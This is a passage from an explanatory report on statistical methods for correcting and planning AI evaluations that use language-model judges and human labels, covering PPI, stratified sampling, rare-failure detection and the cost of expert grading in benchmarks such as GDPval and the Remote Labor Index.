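| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Tuned PPI, labels from each model | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 points |

The judge accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct reasoning but rejected a quarter of Gemma's. With Qwen's error rates, the formula counted those rejections as Gemma's mistakes and put Gemma's score at (0.699 + 0.395 − 1)/0.383, or about 24%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −49 to −19 points, so a team would have confidently concluded that the better model was much worse. Using Gemma's own error rates did not help, because J was only 0.09 for Gemma and the interval for its score ran from 0% to 100%.

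Tuned PPI estimated the direction of the gap correctly but overstated its size, and the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points narrowly excluded the true gap. These figures come from a single random split of the questions, so chance may explain part of the error.

Biology was the worst of the four subjects, but not the only one affected. Across eight comparisons (two judges on four subjects), the interval from the shared Rogan–Gladen correction missed the true difference six times, as often as the interval from the uncorrected verdicts. Tuned PPI, with the same total number of labels, missed it once. These counts come from only two models and two judges, so they do not establish a general failure rate, but they show that the condition can fail in an ordinary comparison.

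Chen and colleagues' data also support this. GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 0.74 on comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.44 on comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on only about 25 votes, so part of the difference may be noise.

A team can check the condition by labelling some of the new system's outputs and comparing the error rates, but a small check can miss a difference large enough to bias the result. On the mathematics questions, J for Mistral Large was 0.40 on Gemma and 0.52 on Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The two models' true scores were 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. In the running example, 200 labels on the new system would measure the change in sensitivity to within about 7 points, which is too imprecise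 to detect the five-point drop that biased the estimate by 7.5 points. The same 200 labels could instead be used to estimate the new system's score directly, to within 4.2 points.

### Modelling the differences

Some differences in error rates have a known cause. Suppose a judge's specificity is 0.8 on short answers and 0.6 on long ones. Its overall specificity is then 0.7 for a system whose bad answers are half short and half long, but 0.62 for a system whose bad answers are nine-tenths long. If 60% of the second system's answers are good, correcting its score with 0.7 would overstate it by 5.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then averaging. This removes the problem if length is the only cause, but each group needs its own labels.

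*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), from October, introduces CaLLM, a method that handles many groups at once. It applies to judges that compare two answers and state how confident they are that people would prefer the first. Suppose the judge is 80% confident on average when the first answer is longer, but people prefer that answer only 65% of the time. CaLLM lowers the judge's confidence in such cases. It checks for such gaps across many groups and levels of confidence, and adjusts the scores until the errors roughly balance within each group, a property called multicalibration.

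CaLLM doesn't need a list of the groups in advance. It turns the two answers into lists of numbers that reflect their content and style, takes the difference, and searches it for patterns in the judge's errors. Tests covered position, length and model-family bias on five sets of preferences, which made 14 combinations because one set lacked the models' names. CaLLM had the smallest error within groups in 11 of them. Compared with the unadjusted judge, it typically reduced this error by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Telling the method which answer was longer reduced the remaining length error by about a third. The corrected judge also matched people's preferences more often, by 4.6 percentage points on average.

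Some of the rival methods in that comparison use no human labels, so CaLLM had an advantage over them, but it also beat simpler adjustments that did use labels. It needs far more labels than the other methods in this section. It was trained on four fifths of each dataset, or about 59,000 comparisons in the largest and 570 in the smallest. By the paper's measure, the remaining position error was 2.8% in the largest dataset and 13.4% in the smallest. CaLLM can't correct errors that don't show up in the numbers describing the answers, and its guarantees are weak for rare groups. A team with 200 labels could still use a CaLLM judge trained on other data and correct its average with PPI, which doesn't require CaLLM's adjustment to be right.

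Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore modelled differences between judges instead of between outputs. In *Beyond Consensus*, they had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and between 86.5% and 95.4% of it was valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

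A majority vote of the 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers had repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts. Rejecting feedback whenever four judges objected cut the largest error to 2.8 points. The regression goes further and applies the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen estimator to every pair of feedback writer i and judge j:

pass rate = θᵢ × Seⱼ + (1 − θᵢ) × (1 − Spⱼ).

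The 14 writers and 14 judges give 196 pass rates, from which a regression estimates 14 true scores and 28 error rates. Without human labels, its estimates mostly reproduced the judges' leniency, with an average error of up to 15.8 points. The researchers then penalised solutions that differed from the scores and error rates measured on the labelled models. With one labelled model, the regression matched the best voting method, and with five, its error was 1.2 points.

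That last figure is less impressive than it looks. Each test used five of the six labelled models for calibration and left only one for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, while the vote's 2.8 is the largest of six. The labelled models' scores were also so close together that guessing each one as the average of the other five, without any judge, gives an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, but labelling five of the models took about 200 hours of work. The regression also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every writer, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's test.

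### Which method suits which situation

A team that can label a random sample of the current system's outputs should use tuned PPI. It has the smallest variance for pass-or-fail labels and does not depend on stable error rates. To compare two systems, the team should label some outputs from each, even if that means fewer labels per system. In Fiedler's tests, this worked much better than using all the labels on one system and assuming the judge treats both alike.

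The Rogan–Gladen estimator is useful when collecting new labels is impossible or too slow, for instance when a dashboard tracks a system that changes every week, or when the team has only a labelled set built from known good and bad outputs. The team then needs a judge with a high J and earlier evidence that the judge's error rates hold across similar systems. Edwards and colleagues suggest recalculating the estimate for a range of plausible error rates. If the judge passes 84% of outputs and its specificity is 0.7, the corrected score is 98% at a sensitivity of 0.85 and 83% at a sensitivity of 0.95. A team that can't narrow the sensitivity should report that range. Fiedler recommends reporting every corrected score with the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval, and stating which system's outputs the labels came from.

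CaLLM suits a team that has thousands of labelled comparisons and acts on individual verdicts, such as choosing which of two answers to show a customer. The Singapore regression suits an organisation that has fully labelled the outputs of several earlier models and runs many judges on each new one. Both methods can fail unnoticed when a new model makes a new kind of mistake, so both still need human labels for a small random sample of its outputs.

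## How many outputs to label, and which ones, 2024 to 2026

A team that wants to correct its judge with a random sample has to choose the size of the sample before it knows how good the judge is. In May 2026 Kim turned the variance of the corrected estimate into a planning rule. The team first works out n*, the number of human labels it would need without a judge. With n human labels and N judge verdicts, including the verdicts on the labelled outputs, the variance is the one for two-phase sampling,

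Var(Y) × [ (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N ].

Setting this equal to Var(Y)/n* and solving for n gives

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N).

In Kim's example, a team wants the precision of 200 human labels and has 2,000 verdicts from a judge with a ρ² of 0.7. It needs 0.3/(0.005 − 0.00035), or 65 human labels. However many verdicts it adds, it will still need at least 200 × (1 − ρ²), or 60. With a ρ² of 0.5, the highest possible for a judge weaker than the system it evaluates, the team needs at least 100.

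| ρ² | Labels needed with 400 verdicts | Labels needed with 2,000 verdicts | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.385 (running example) | 153 | 128 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The same rule works for a target margin of error. To measure a true score of 60% to within 5 points, a team needs 369 human labels without a judge, or 231 with 10,000 verdicts from the judge in the running example.

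The weak point is ρ², which the team has to estimate from earlier data or a pilot study. If a pilot of 30 outputs gives a ρ² of 0.7, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.85, so the floor for n* = 200 could be anywhere from 31 to 107 labels. A team that labels 65 outputs because it expects a ρ² of 0.7 will get the precision of 126 labels instead of 200 if ρ² is actually 0.5. Its evaluation estimate will still be unbiased, but the confidence interval will be wider than planned. Kim therefore recommends planning with a deliberately low value of ρ².

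### Labelling more where the judge is less reliable

The planning rule uses one ρ² for all outputs, but most judges do better on some outputs than on others. A judge may reliably check an answer about the capital of France but not one about the best way to cook a hamburger. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, use this example to argue for dividing the outputs into strata, such as types of question, before any labelling. The team then applies tuned PPI in each stratum with its own weight λₖ and combines the results by the strata's shares of all outputs, wₖ:

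estimate = sum over strata of wₖ × [ average of Y + λₖ × (average of F over the judge-only set − average of F over the calibration sample) ].

Fisch and colleagues prove that for an average, the variance in large samples is at most that of tuned PPI with a single weight. The team can also label a larger share of the outputs in some strata than in others. The best number of labels for a stratum is proportional to wₖ × sₖ, where sₖ is the standard deviation of Y − λₖF in that stratum and measures how much the human labels still vary after the correction.

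The earlier example with 2,000 odd-looking and 8,000 ordinary outputs shows how much each step gains. On the odd outputs the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the human labels. To give the running example's overall error rates, it must wrongly pass 4.5% of the ordinary outputs and wrongly fail another 4.5%. With 200 human labels, the margins are:

| Method | Odd outputs labelled | Ordinary outputs labelled | Margin of error | Effective sample size |
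|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | about 40 | about 160 | ±6.8 points | 200 |
| Tuned PPI, one weight | about 40 | about 160 | ±5.4 points | 321 |
| Stratified, separate weights | 40 | 160 | ±4.7 points | 417 |
| Stratified, best allocation | 60 | 140 | ±4.6 points | 442 |

Separate weights help because they make it possible to ignore the judge on the odd outputs and rely on it more on the ordinary ones. Moving 20 labels from the ordinary outputs to the odd ones adds little.

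Kim also found that unequal allocation usually saves few labels. If ρ² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, unequal allocation reduces the number of human labels by up to 12.9% compared with labelling both at the same rate. If the values are 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is just over 2%. The savings are small because the best labelling rates depend on standard deviations, which differ less than variances. In the second case, the unexplained variances are 0.4 and 0.7, but their square roots are 0.63 and 0.84.

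A bad allocation can waste many more labels than a good one saves. In another of Kim's examples, there are two strata of 500 outputs each, ρ² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the goal is to match the precision of 200 labels. The best design takes 94 labels, 33 from the first stratum and 61 from the second. Labelling both strata at the same rate takes about 102, and a design that puts 150 labels in the first stratum and 45 in the second takes 195.

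### Reweighting and active sampling

Instead of setting quotas for a few strata, a team can give every output its own probability of being labelled. Write π for that probability, and let L be 1 if a person labels the output and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then

(1/N) × sum over all N outputs of [ F + (L/π) × (Y − F) ].

If an output has a 5% chance of being labelled, it counts twenty times when a person labels it, because it also represents nineteen similar outputs that nobody labelled. The average of L/π is 1, so each output contributes F + (Y − F) = Y on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however accurate the judge is, as long as the team sets the labelling probabilities itself and none is zero.

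If people label 60 of the 2,000 unusual outputs, each one's chance of being labelled, π, is 0.03, so each label represents about 33.3 outputs. If the judge passes 18 more of those 60 than people do, it passes an estimated 18/0.03 = 600 too many of the 2,000. The judge passed 6,600 of all 10,000 outputs, and its errors on the ordinary ones cancel out, so the estimated pass rate is (6,600 − 600)/10,000 = 60%.

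Zrnic and Candès developed this into active sampling in 2024. As Fisch and colleagues describe it, the method is more likely to label an output when the judge is less confident about it, then reweights in a similar way. It works less well when the judge is confident but wrong. If such an output has a 2% chance of being labelled and is chosen, its label counts fifty times, which moves the estimate by half a percentage point in a pool of 10,000. The estimate remains unbiased, but a few such outputs can make it very noisy.

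A simpler design does nearly as well in practice. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, took datasets with complete human labels, hid the labels, and revealed only those that each method selected. The simpler design, their baseline, sorts outputs into ten bins by the judge's score, has people label the same share of each bin, and averages the labels, weighting each bin by its size. The scores affect only which outputs people label. On three sets of human preferences, with a quarter of the items labelled, the best fixed linear correction reduced the baseline's squared error by only a further 1% to 5%.

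The running example shows why so little is left to correct. Suppose a team splits the outputs into those the judge passes and those it fails, then labels the same share of each. The variance of the human labels is about 0.149 among the passes and 0.145 among the fails, which averages to 0.148. Tuned PPI leaves the same variance, 0.24 × (1 − 0.385) = 0.148. All outputs in a group have the same verdict, so the verdict can't explain any more of the variation. Finer-grained scores still vary a little within a bin, which is why Liu and colleagues found a small remaining gain that was larger with fewer bins.

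Active methods did not reliably beat this baseline either. Liu and colleagues tested a recent version of active sampling, designed to cope with misleading confidence, on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. It had a lower error than random labelling for 18 of the 19, but beat the ten-bin baseline for only four. Another method, which used pilot labels to adjust the quotas, beat quotas based on the judge's scores for 17 of the 19. But its 95% intervals contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time, and on the preference data it beat the baseline in just one of eight settings. A team with a few hundred labels and a judge that gives graded scores should therefore probably start with the baseline, which needs no pilot or fitted weight.

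The scores used for sorting can also come from the model being evaluated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, also from 2026, uses the model's confidence to form the strata, without assuming that this confidence is an accurate probability of being correct. That October paper compares using labels this way with using them to measure a judge's error rates, and finds that the better choice depends on how well the judge separates good outputs from bad and on the prices of automated and human review.

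Many teams also check the results as labels come in and stop once the interval clears their target. Ordinary 95% intervals are unreliable when used this way, because each check is another chance to clear the target by luck. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives intervals that stay valid however often the team checks. It chooses outputs to label at random, using a method that adapts as labels arrive. In simulations with 500 to 1,500 human labels, it needed fewer labels than the other methods tested, and its intervals stayed valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the outputs. The random selection guarantees that the intervals stay valid even with a bad judge, though the method is then less efficient.

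### One rater on many outputs, or several on fewer

A team with money for 200 ratings can have one person rate each of 200 outputs or two people rate each of 100. Let γ again be the variance between raters of the same output, divided by the variance in quality between outputs. With R ratings in total and k raters per output, there are R/k outputs, and the variance of the average is proportional to

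(1 + γ/k) / (R/k) = (k + γ)/R.

For a fixed number of ratings, the variance is lowest at k = 1, because rating a new output reduces both the noise between raters and the noise from sampling outputs, while a second rating of the same output reduces only the first. Chaganty and colleagues measured a γ of 1.00 for the overall quality of summaries. At that value, using two raters per summary instead of one raises the variance by half, and using three doubles it.

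A good judge reduces the variance added by rating each output more than once, but does not eliminate it. If r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the average rating an output would get from unlimited raters, the numerator becomes k(1 − r²) + γ. With r² = 0.5 and γ = 1, going from one rater to two raises the variance by a third, compared with a half without the judge.

Having several raters label each output makes sense when outputs are expensive to produce, as when an agent has to run for hours. Without a judge, the best number of raters per output is about √(γ × c/d), where c is the cost of producing an output and d is the cost of a rating. If γ = 1 and an output costs four times as much as a rating, the best number is about two.

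Repeated ratings are also necessary when the evaluation defines the correct label as the majority view. Suppose most raters would call 60% of outputs good, but each rater disagrees with the majority on a random 20% of outputs. With one rater per output, the measured share would average 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), however many outputs the team labels. A majority vote of three raters would bring it to 57.9%. If the disagreement is not random, more votes may not settle it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that many rating criteria have several valid interpretations, which a single label per item hides.

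A team that uses one rater per output should still have a second person rate a few dozen outputs, because it can't estimate γ from single ratings.

### Samples of a few dozen

The usual formulas become unreliable with only a few dozen labels. If a system succeeds on all 20 test items, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 100%. The Wilson score interval avoids this by calculating the standard error for each possible true score and including the scores that are compatible with the result. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

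The bootstrap, a popular alternative, repeatedly resamples the observed data and measures how much the average changes. Arawjo tested it in September 2026 on eight prompts for a small model that sorts support tickets, repeatedly drawing 20 tickets at random from a pool of 120. The simplest bootstrap's 95% intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference in 88% of the draws, and a more refined version's intervals did so in 82%. Choosing the prompt with the best average picked the wrong one 43% of the time. With 80 tickets, a more cautious method could rule out the worst prompt in 97% of the draws.

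Correcting a judge adds the problem of estimating the tuning weight from the same few labels. According to Arawjo, Eyre and Madras found that PPI performs poorly with very few labels, and sometimes worse than the labels alone. Liu and colleagues credit them with a remedy, regularised regression, which adds a penalty that keeps the fitted weight from following the noise. In the simplest form of such a regression, the weight is

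λ = Cov(Y, F) / (Var(F) + penalty).

The penalty shrinks the weight towards zero. A weight that is somewhat too small only reduces the gain, but one that is far too large can make the estimate worse.

Arawjo's software library, evalstats, uses a related adjustment and does not report corrected results when there are fewer than 15 human labels per condition (each system or version being compared). Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and a ρ² of at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, the judge is not worth using. Even at 0.4 the saving is modest, because 30 human labels combined with the judge's scores are only as informative as about 47 human labels alone, as in the essay study.

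Correcting small samples is useful because a judge's bias can hide a real difference. Arawjo illustrates this with a simulated comparison of two versions of a program that gives feedback on practice job interviews, one of which is instructed to write more plainly. A judge scored both versions on the same 60 interviews, on a 25-point scale, and put the plain version 0.08 points behind, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The simulated judge gave longer feedback higher scores, and the plain version wrote shorter feedback. A person then scored 15 randomly chosen interviews for each version. After correction, the plain version was 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Its true advantage in the simulation was 1.5 points.

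The judge's agreement with the human scores was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and many teams would have accepted that as proof that it needed no correction. Whether the correction changes the verdict also depends on luck. When Arawjo repeated the simulation 60 times, it did so in about 63% of the runs.

A small sample can also make a judge look perfect. If a judge matches people on all 30 labelled outputs, PPI treats it as perfect, although a judge that errs on almost 10% of outputs would match on all 30 one time in twenty. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. This keeps the measured bias at zero but widens the interval.

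Official guidance gives teams little help in deciding how many outputs to label, or which ones. Arawjo reports that under proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, evaluators should give confidence intervals and carry out "error mitigation" for language-model judges. Such guidance often doesn't specify a method, and most existing recommendations assume large benchmarks.

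### Choosing and checking a judge

More verdicts can't make up for choosing the wrong judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured how many verdicts each judge needed to pick the same winner as people did in at least 95% of repeated draws, using 23 pairs of systems for which people had a clear preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs. Claude Sonnet failed on 6 pairs at every sample size tested, Claude Opus on 8 and OpenAI's Luna on 16. Haiku, the cheapest of the three Claude models, was the best judge among them here, so the most capable model may not be the best judge for a given task. Human votes reached the 95% threshold on every pair, with 25 votes on 15 pairs, 50 on 7 and 100 on 1.

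It takes fewer labels to detect a bad judge than to choose between two good ones. Suppose two judges agree with people on 82% and 86% of outputs. Only the first agrees with people on 6% of outputs, and only the second does on 10%. With 200 labelled outputs, the margin of error on the four-point difference is 5.5 points, which is too large to tell which judge is better. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 380 labels. Using the same labels to choose a judge and then correct its scores could also bias the corrected scores.

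In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a judge's reliability with fewer labels by choosing more carefully which outputs to label. Other language models first score every output. The program computes how well the judge's scores correlate with theirs over the whole set, then draws 20 random subsets of the size the team can afford to label and picks the one whose correlation is closest to that of the whole set. People label only that subset. The idea is that if the judge's agreement with the other models is typical in a subset, its agreement with people is probably typical there too.

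The tests used five judges on 15 sets of ratings of stories, summaries and medical texts, with 5 to 50 labels. On average, the method's reliability estimates had 18.7% less error than those from a random subset, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same error. But it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, so it probably helps mostly by avoiding the worst subsets. Its advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. With 50 labels, it beat random selection in fewer than half of the individual trials on two of the four measures of reliability.

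The method estimates a judge's reliability, but Unell and colleagues say it does not address which judge to choose. The chosen subset also isn't a simple random sample, and the team doesn't know each output's chance of selection, so PPI's guarantee doesn't cover a correction based on those labels. A team that needs both a reliability figure and a corrected score should label a random sample, which works for both if the team has already chosen its judge and prompt.

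Some teams cannot choose their sample size. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) describes an industrial project with as few as 25 expert-labelled samples per model, and proposes a measure of alignment for such sparse data. With 25 labels, a measured agreement of 80% has a 95% Wilson interval from about 61% to 91%, so most judges would be hard to tell apart.

The labels used to choose a judge should also come from the kind of people whose opinion the evaluation is meant to reflect. Narayanan examined a judge whose scores tracked the ratings of three experts but not those of five crowd workers, and found that it predicted the crowd's ratings no worse than the experts' ratings did. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so a check for noisy raters would not have revealed that the groups were measuring different things.

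### Rare failures

A random sample is a poor way to study rare but serious failures. If a share p of outputs fail, the chance of seeing no failures in n labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with n = 200 gives p = 1.5%, so a team that finds no failures in 200 labels can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1.5%. A product with a million conversations a month could still have up to 15,000 failures a month. The upper limit is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels with no failures.

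A judge can find failures much faster. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain a serious failure, and that the judge flags 90% of the failures and 1% of the acceptable transcripts:

| | Transcripts | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,089 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 98,911 | 10 |

A random sample of 200 transcripts would most likely contain no failures, while 200 of the flagged ones would contain about 17. But labeling the flagged transcripts doesn't show how many failures the judge missed. If people label 1,000 unflagged transcripts and find no failures, the upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate still allows about 300 missed failures, three times as many as exist.

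The example also shows why most flags are false when failures are rare. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90/1,089 or 8%, even though the judge is right on 99% of transcripts. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had this problem with its automated judges. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of them, each checking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or giving a false fact. Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations produced 140,000 flags, and a second language model did not confirm 94% of the flags. An upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge once cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product's answers had not become worse.

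The team made three changes. It chose the model separately for each judge, rewrote the instructions to fail only clear and material problems, and for most judges ran the same model several times, flagging an output only if every run failed it. If each run wrongly flags 10% of acceptable outputs and catches 95% of real failures, and the runs err independently, requiring three runs to agree lowers those rates to 0.1% and 86%. In practice both rates should fall less, because runs of the same model tend to make the same errors.

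On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the original judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (a precision of 0.6%). After the changes, there were 88 flags, of which 43 were correct (49%). An analyst now reads about two flags for each real problem, down from 167.

These figures cover only the cases that the judges flagged, so they don't show how many failures the new settings miss. To check this, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 cases with obvious, severe failures, had people review them, and found that the new judges caught every one. Each judge was tested on between 12 and 79 of these cases. A judge that caught 12 out of 12 could still have a true capture rate as low as 73.5%, and one that caught 79 out of 79 could have a rate as low as 95.4%. The new instructions also tell many of the judges to let uncertain cases pass, so they probably catch a smaller share of the subtler failures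 in real conversations.

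## Expert evaluation becomes the bottleneck, 2025 to 2026

A team plans its evaluation in labels but pays for it in hours of work. In 2008 a crowd worker could label a short text for a fraction of a cent. When the output is a legal memo or a 3D model of a building, only a specialist can judge it, and the specialist may need an hour or more. The cost of labelling one version of a system is

cost = outputs × raters per output × hours per rating × hourly pay.

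Suppose three experts rate each of 1,000 outputs, and each rating takes 20 minutes at $100 an hour. The labels then cost 1,000 × 3 × 1/3 × $100 = $100,000. If the true score is 60%, the margin of error is 3.0 percentage points. Halving it takes 4,000 outputs and $400,000.

An automated judge reduces this bill, but not by an order of magnitude. By Kim's planning rule, a team with 10,000 verdicts from the judge in the running example could match the precision of 1,000 human labels with only 640, which would cost $64,000.

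### What multiplies the bill

The $100,000 pays for scoring one version once. The next version produces new outputs, which the team also has to label, so a developer who tests a new version every month would spend $1.2 million a year. The cost also rises in proportion to the time it takes to read the outputs. If agents work for hours and produce files that take two hours to check instead of 20 minutes, scoring each version would cost $600,000.

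Small differences between systems raise the cost fastest. For two systems that both score around 60%, each tested on its own n outputs, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.24/n). Setting this equal to the difference d gives n = 1.84/d². At $100 per output, the costs are:

| Difference to detect | Outputs per system | Cost for both systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 184 | $37,000 |
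| 5 points | 738 | $148,000 |
| 2 points | 4,610 | $922,000 |
| 1 point | 18,440 | $3.7 million |

Even with these numbers, a real difference of the stated size would be statistically significant only about half the time. Giving both systems the same tasks usually helps, because some tasks are hard for both.

Leading systems are often this close. Mercor, a company that builds AI tests with professionals, publishes a set of leaderboards called *APEX Benchmarks*, which includes multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5%, plus or minus 4.9. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the two-point difference is √(4.7² + 4.9²) = 6.8 points. Reducing it to two points would take between 11 and 12 times as many tasks.

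Hourly pay varies about as much as any other term in the formula. Unell and colleagues cite a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, which would raise the cost of the 1,000 outputs to $500,000. In a medical case study, they estimate that choosing outputs with their method instead of at random saves $1,041.67, or about two hours of work at that rate. At the low end, OpenAI's researchers priced the time of experts in 44 occupations at median US wages, which works out to about $47 an hour. They caution that this probably understates the cost of such experienced people.

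### GDPval

That estimate comes from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of whether models can do professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in their occupation wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's. The files weren't labeled by source, but the experts may sometimes have guessed it, because Grok's responses occasionally included the model's name.

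Seven models each did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first review of a model's work on a task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. If every comparison had cost that much, grading would have cost about $170,000 for one model and $1.2 million for all seven. Repeat reviews of the same task were probably quicker, but the experts' actual pay was probably higher.

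Even at this cost, the score is not very precise. The experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The margin of error is somewhere between 2.2 and 6.6 points. It would be 2.2 points if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, but they cover only 220 tasks, and it would be 6.6 points if the nine comparisons for each task always came out the same way.

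Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. They scored each verdict 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the professional's was, and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as 1 minus the gap between two scores. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the grader and an expert. Random verdicts with no ties would average 50%.

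The grader could replace few expert labels, even though it agrees with experts only five percentage points less often than another expert does. If wins were evenly split and nobody called a tie, the squared correlation between its verdicts and an expert's would be only 0.10. Using the grader to correct the estimate would therefore cut the number of comparisons by at most about 10%, which would save about $17,000 per model. A second expert in the grader's place would do little better, with a squared correlation of 0.17, because individual expert verdicts are so noisy.

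The grader agreed less with experts when grading work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other researchers' finding that language-model judges favor their own output. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Some required internet access, and three software tasks required programming languages other than Python.

The time experts spend checking work also limits how much a company gains from using a model. A professional needed 404 minutes on average for one of these tasks, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But if an expert reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the task whenever the result is not good enough, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. Most of the lost time comes from redoing tasks, since GPT-5's win rate was only 39%. Even if its work were always good enough, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking it, so the process could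 be at most 3.6 times as fast.

### The Remote Labor Index

Human checking can take much less effort when most of the work is obviously bad. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video, game design and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent received the client's brief and files for each project. Trained evaluators and subject experts then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. Three evaluators voted on each case, and the majority decided.

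An evaluation took only 11.4 minutes on average, which adds up to 137 hours per agent, or $13,700 at $100 an hour. Evaluators were this quick because their instructions were to stop as soon as they found a critical flaw, and many agents delivered corrupted files or videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Comparing the evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate with the experts' 70.8% on GDPval is misleading, because the evaluators failed nearly every project. Manus, the best agent at the October 2025 launch, completed only 2.5% of projects acceptably. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time. When evaluators compared two agents' work and could call a tie, they agreed in 56.9% of cases.

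Mazeika and colleagues therefore checked the verdicts in other ways. They reviewed every pass, and two of them re-evaluated work from 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. Even with no errors in 50 cases, the rate of wrong fails could be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score.

They expected evaluations to take longer as agents improved and their mistakes became harder to see. If each evaluation took 109 minutes, as on GDPval, the cost per agent would rise from $13,700 to about $131,000.

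The agents have since improved a great deal. In a 2026 update, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects acceptably, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Better models explain only part of the increase, because the agents in the Center for AI Safety update also had up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticised their work before they submitted it.

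For the same update, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation that helped create the index, tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent. This judge opened both sets of files in the relevant applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its pass threshold so that its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. They then ran it on two newer models:

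| | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as people did, but its scores for the newer ones were two to three times too high. It passed only about 3% of the earlier models' work, so it can't have passed more than about 3% of their unacceptable work. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, so it must have passed at least 12% of its unacceptable work. The judge's specificity had therefore fallen, and a correction based on the old error rates would have failed on the new models.

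The judge probably failed because checking this work takes the same skills as doing it. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking image with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect its geometry to notice this. AI agents are still unreliable at operating such software. The Center for AI Safety concluded that the automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute performance.

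### When there are not enough experts

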